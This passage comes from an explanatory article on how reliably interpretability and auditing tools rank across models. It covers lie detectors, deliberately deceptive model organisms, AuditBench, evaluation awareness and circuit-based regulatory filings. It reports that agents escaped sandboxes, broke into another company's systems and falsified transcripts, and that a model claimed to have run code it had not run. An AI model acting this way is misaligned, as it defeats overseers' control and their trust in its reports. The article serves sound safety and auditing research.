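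Kempf and colleagues also tested both methods on a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice and on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The results were unusually consistent across three model families. The methods mainly tied, with about equal accuracy in all three comparisons, but the language-model method described the differences in more general terms each time. For example, it reported that one Gemini version uses tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

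### Lie detectors

Research on lie detection also shows that the methods that work best on familiar models or types of lie may not work best on unfamiliar ones. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* summarises a 2025 comparison by Anthropic researchers, in which simple methods did best across five kinds of dishonest model. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking a model separately whether its own statement was a lie detected lies with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing.

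In a later study, Anthropic collected lies that open-weight models told in 12 settings and trained detectors on them. ZenML's *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors for AI Safety* (2026) reports that training raised the detectors' score from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie. On new kinds they scored only about 0.70 to 0.75, often worse than a larger model that was just told to look for lies. Which method scores higher therefore depends on whether the test resembles the training data.

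White-box detectors can fail even more badly. EleutherAI tested five linear probes, and each gave significantly inverted results on at least one new dataset, meaning it tended to rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies. Even a probe that did well on the original data would rank below random guessing on such a dataset.

Some of these failures may come from the organisms. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many organisms fail this requirement, which makes both good and bad results for lie detectors hard to interpret. Most of the seven families they surveyed offered only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector that finds no lie in such a model may be right. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new organisms whose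 written reasoning reveals what they believe, and these would be a better basis for ranking detectors.

### Are model organisms too easy for white-box tools?

Most model organisms come from brief training on one narrow topic, which may make their hidden behaviours unusually easy to detect from their internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), who had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after such training. The agent identified the topic of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A behaviour that emerges gradually from a large and varied training run might not leave such a concentrated trace in the activations.

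Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in their own experiments. In an early draft, they trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret, and white-box tools were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. When they added ten times as much unrelated chat data, most of that advantage disappeared. The secret and the base model were the same in both drafts, so the training data changed how well the white-box tools performed.

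If organisms do favour white-box tools, the black-box lead in AuditBench is even more surprising. But the benchmark's white-box tools mostly examine the finished model without comparing its activations with those of the original Llama, the kind of comparison Minder and colleagues made. A tool that made this comparison could do very well on AuditBench, but it would be hard to tell whether it detects hidden behaviour in general or only traces of narrow training.

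The organisms could also put black-box tools at a disadvantage, because their training against confession used black-box attacks. One reader of the LessWrong post on *AuditBench* had expected this to favor white-box tools and was surprised that they lost about as much effectiveness as the black-box ones. Another replied that the result reflects the limits of current white-box tools more than what better ones could achieve. Both points seem fair, since the benchmark covers five white-box tools, and the agent often failed to use what they revealed.

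Behaviours that nobody trained in on purpose would make a better test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models that avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, because models trained to lie may not resemble naturally dishonest ones. Kane and colleagues tried their method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it didn't run. Fine-tuning 5% of the trainable parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as fine-tuning all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. Running AuditBench's 13 configurations on the same Qwen model would show whether the tools keep their order for a behaviour that arose by itself.

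## What does an unstable ranking mean for audits of frontier models?

If rankings are unstable, an auditor can't justify using a tool on a frontier model just because it ranked first on smaller open models. The auditor also needs to know how often the tool finds hidden problems in the model under audit, and usually only the developer can measure that.

### From benchmark winner to audit tool

Suppose an auditor has to check an unreleased model for hidden goals. Method A found more of them than method B in open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the auditor uses A. This choice needs at least three assumptions:

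| Assumption | How to test it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| A still beats B in a larger model | Run both on open models of increasing size, then on the target | Anyone, for open models. For the target, white-box methods need access to its internals |
| A still beats B after different training | Train model organisms from the target in several ways and run both methods on them | The developer, or an outsider who may fine-tune the target |
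| A still beats B on an unknown behaviour | Tune both methods on some types of behaviour and test them on others | The same people, and only indirectly |

Rankings have changed both when the model changed and when its training changed. Exact patching fell from first place in GPT-2 to ninth in Qwen, and AuditBench's white-box tools lost their advantage when only the models' training against confessing changed. The assumption about unknown behaviours is the hardest to check, because tests include only behaviours that somebody has thought of.

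The type of task may matter too. Circuit benchmarks mostly score the next token after a short prompt, while an auditor may worry about what a frontier model does over hours of work with tools. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

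### What outside auditors can reach

White-box tools need access to the model's activations, and building a model organism means fine-tuning the model. An outsider without access to the weights therefore can't run most of the tests in the table, even if the original ranking came from a good benchmark.

Investigators sometimes have even less to work with. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. No ranking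 of tools would have helped much, since even black-box tools require querying the model.

Access before a release can be better. Anthropic gave outside groups, including government organisations, Claude Mythos Preview to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control (*System Card*, 2026). The card for the later Mythos 5.2 also covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If this access includes activations and fine-tuning, the evaluators could test the auditor's assumptions on the target itself.

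### White-box tools before a release

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview contains about 30 pages of white-box analyses of destructive actions, cover-ups and unspoken awareness of being tested. The analyses use vectors for emotion-like states, SAE features and activation verbalisers, which describe activations in words. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card, Anthropic trained the SAE on a snapshot of Mythos Preview. Training on the model itself avoids borrowing features from another model, but it doesn't show how many problems the SAE would miss.

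More evidence has been published on one kind of verbaliser, the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two models that start as copies of the target model. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. They are trained together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. This objective doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the descriptions need checking.

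Researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and altered prompts. For example, Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian for no obvious reason, and NLAs helped researchers trace this to malformed training data. Once researchers have found the faulty data, it no longer matters much whether NLAs are the best tool.

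*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that NLAs indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The false-alarm rate, measured on ordinary deployment data where there was no test to notice, was 4%. A result just above 5% is therefore weak evidence of awareness, but a much higher one would be hard to dismiss.

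These checks support particular findings, but they don't measure how many problems NLAs would miss in Opus 4.6. The closest evidence is an auditing benchmark built on the deliberately misaligned model that Anthropic introduced in 2025. In Anthropic's results, quoted by Machine Herald (2026), an auditing agent succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials without NLAs and in 12% to 15% with them. That misaligned model is older than Opus 4.6, so using this result to choose a tool for Opus 4.6 requires the assumptions in the table above.

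It also shows that a tool can rank first and still be of little use in an audit. Suppose that 10% of models like the target have a hidden goal, and that a tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds 15% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the probability that the target has one from 10% to only 8.6%. If it finds 90%, the probability falls to 1.1%. Running a weak tool many times could help, but the auditor would then have to pick out the right report from many wrong ones.

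Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little". This matters for claims such as the one in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely, given the company's alignment assessment. The assessment includes far more than white-box tools, but the argument still depends on how likely the whole process was to find such misalignment if it existed. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

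### Comparing scores across models

The Mythos 5.2 card also gives scores from a white-box process. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 6 or more means the state is connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

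Reading the increase from 32% to 43% as real assumes that the process works equally well on each model. Suppose that awareness shaped a choice in 48% of transcripts from both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the process detected two thirds of those cases in Opus 5 and 90% in Mythos 5.2, it would still report 32% and 43%. One way to check would be to insert known cases of awareness into each model's activations, for example by steering. The complaint in cheema's post is that the card offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, which is a separate issue.

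### Anthropic's December 2026 update

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how models work but now favours projects likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

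One reason for the change is that black-box monitoring may get worse. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, white-box tools could overtake black-box tools on frontier models, even though white-box tools trail on AuditBench's Llama models. This isn't certain, because most of AuditBench's black-box tools elicit revealing text rather than read a model's reasoning.

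There is little independent evidence on how well such monitors work. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### One model, two contradictory statements

Unstable methods could also become a legal problem. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to file technical documentation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes the relevant passages. Under Annex IV, the documentation must cover the general logic of the system and its algorithms, and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these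 passages requires a circuit, but a provider could file one as evidence of how its system works.

Mahale tested whether two competent analysts would file compatible statements about the same model, using GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. The test varied seven choices, using only options from published work: the discovery method, what replaces the rest of the model, the type of counterfactual, the metric, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt wording and the random seed. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The same code then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour comes mainly from early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread.

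The main result is the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If six of ten analysts point to early layers and four to late layers, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, which is a flip rate of 53%. Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the circuit is widely spread and mainly in early layers, came from 41.1% of analyses. The next most common, that it is sparse and mainly in late layers, came from 28.5%.

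Agreeing on one choice in advance helps less than one might expect:

| What the analysts agree on | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| What replaces the rest of the model | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, which the statement also leaves out | 27.1% |

The figure for the discovery method is the most relevant to rankings. Even if everyone agreed on the best method, about 70% of pairs would still disagree. But Mahale varied the method only within the EAP family, so the choice between less similar methods could matter more.

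The 73.2% probably overstates how much analysts would disagree in practice. A third of the circuits had ten edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and few analysts would treat these as equally good accounts of the same behaviour. The 27.1% shouldn't be too reassuring, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which all led to the same statement, as did random circuits of that size. When the statement included size, the flip rate among circuits of the same size was between 34% and 58% for sizes up to 2,000 edges. Overall, real circuits still led to more consistent statements than random ones of the same size.

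Differences between circuits may matter less if the circuits do the same job. Makou and colleagues found that they did when only the input words varied, but Mahale's circuits behaved differently from one another. On a given sentence, two circuits were both right or both wrong 60% of the time, hardly more than chance. This suggests that changing the analysis can change what a circuit does as well as which edges it contains.

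Mahale tested only one small model on one task, and it is unclear whether a larger model would make the statements more or less consistent. As of August 2026, a second test on Pythia-160M was publicly planned but had not yet run. Mahale's result is a good reason to ask for the same check before anyone files a circuit for a larger system, but we can't infer from it how often such filings would conflict.

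### What auditors could do instead

The most direct remedy is to compare tools on model organisms built from the target model. The developer would train copies to have known behaviours, keep some copies harmless, and have auditors run each tool without knowing which copy is which. The developer should use several training procedures, because AuditBench's results changed with the procedure. Brief training on one topic can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so the test may still overstate how often white-box tools detect the behaviours. The results would be better evidence than a ranking from another model, but repeatedly fine-tuning a frontier model would take a lot of compute.

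Detection and false-alarm rates are more useful than ranks, especially if auditors report them separately for each type of behaviour. In this hypothetical example, an auditor tests two methods on 100 organisms:

| When the hidden behaviour appears | Organisms | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every conversation | 60 | 57 | 42 |
| Only on certain topics | 30 | 27 | 21 |
| Only when the model thinks nobody is watching | 10 | 1 | 8 |
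| All types | 100 | 85 | 71 |

Method A scores 14 points higher than Method B but misses nine of the ten organisms that misbehave only when the context suggests they are unmonitored. An auditor who worries most about that type should use B, or both methods. Using both would find at least 92 of the 100 organisms. If A wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless models and B wrongly flags 10, using both would produce between 10 and 15 false alarms.

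Combining two methods helps only if they fail on different models. If each fails on 40% of models, both could fail together on anywhere from none to 40%. Emotion vectors, SAE features and verbalisers all read activations, so all three could miss a goal that is inactive when the auditor records those activations. Adding a black-box tool that puts the model in realistic situations would probably help more than adding another way to read the same activations.

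Estimating these rates also requires enough test models. In the test by Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic's auditors judged every model correctly, but there were only three saboteurs and two harmless models. The result is encouraging but leaves both rates very uncertain. If we treat each audit as an independent trial, auditors with a detection rate of only 37% would still catch all three saboteurs about 5% of the time, and auditors with a false-alarm rate of 78% would clear both harmless models about as often.

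Auditors should also choose their methods and settings before they see any results, so they can't keep trying tools until one gives a convenient answer. Choosing in advance doesn't make the answer right, because two auditors with identical settings can agree and both be wrong. Mahale proposes declaring every defensible setting in advance and reporting what share of the resulting analyses supports the filed statement. The required share would be 80%, 90% or 95%, depending on how strict the regulator is, and the 41.1% in GPT-2 Small would fall short of all three. For a frontier model, an auditor would have to sample from the possible settings, since thousands of full analyses would take too much compute.

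### Does an audit need the best tool?

An auditor may only need to know that a tool works well enough on the target model, not which tool is best. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifts to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress with experiments. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change, recommends testable tasks that stand in for important safety problems in today's models. A tool that does well on such a task in the target model is worth using even if it ranked fourth on GPT-2.

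A lower-ranked tool can also be easier to set up. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons of open models as detectors, with no extra training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An auditor with a week and no labelled data might reasonably choose neurons over a higher-scoring classifier.

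Broad tiers may then be enough to draw up a shortlist. An auditor can leave out methods that consistently rank low, such as steering with SAE features chosen by their labels, and spend the available time testing the rest on the target model.

This argument works well when auditors find a problem, because they can check the finding independently of the tool that led to it. It is weaker when they find nothing, since even a top-tier tool may miss most cases. In AuditBench's hardest group, an auditor with the best tool on the list would have done little better than one who just talked to the model.
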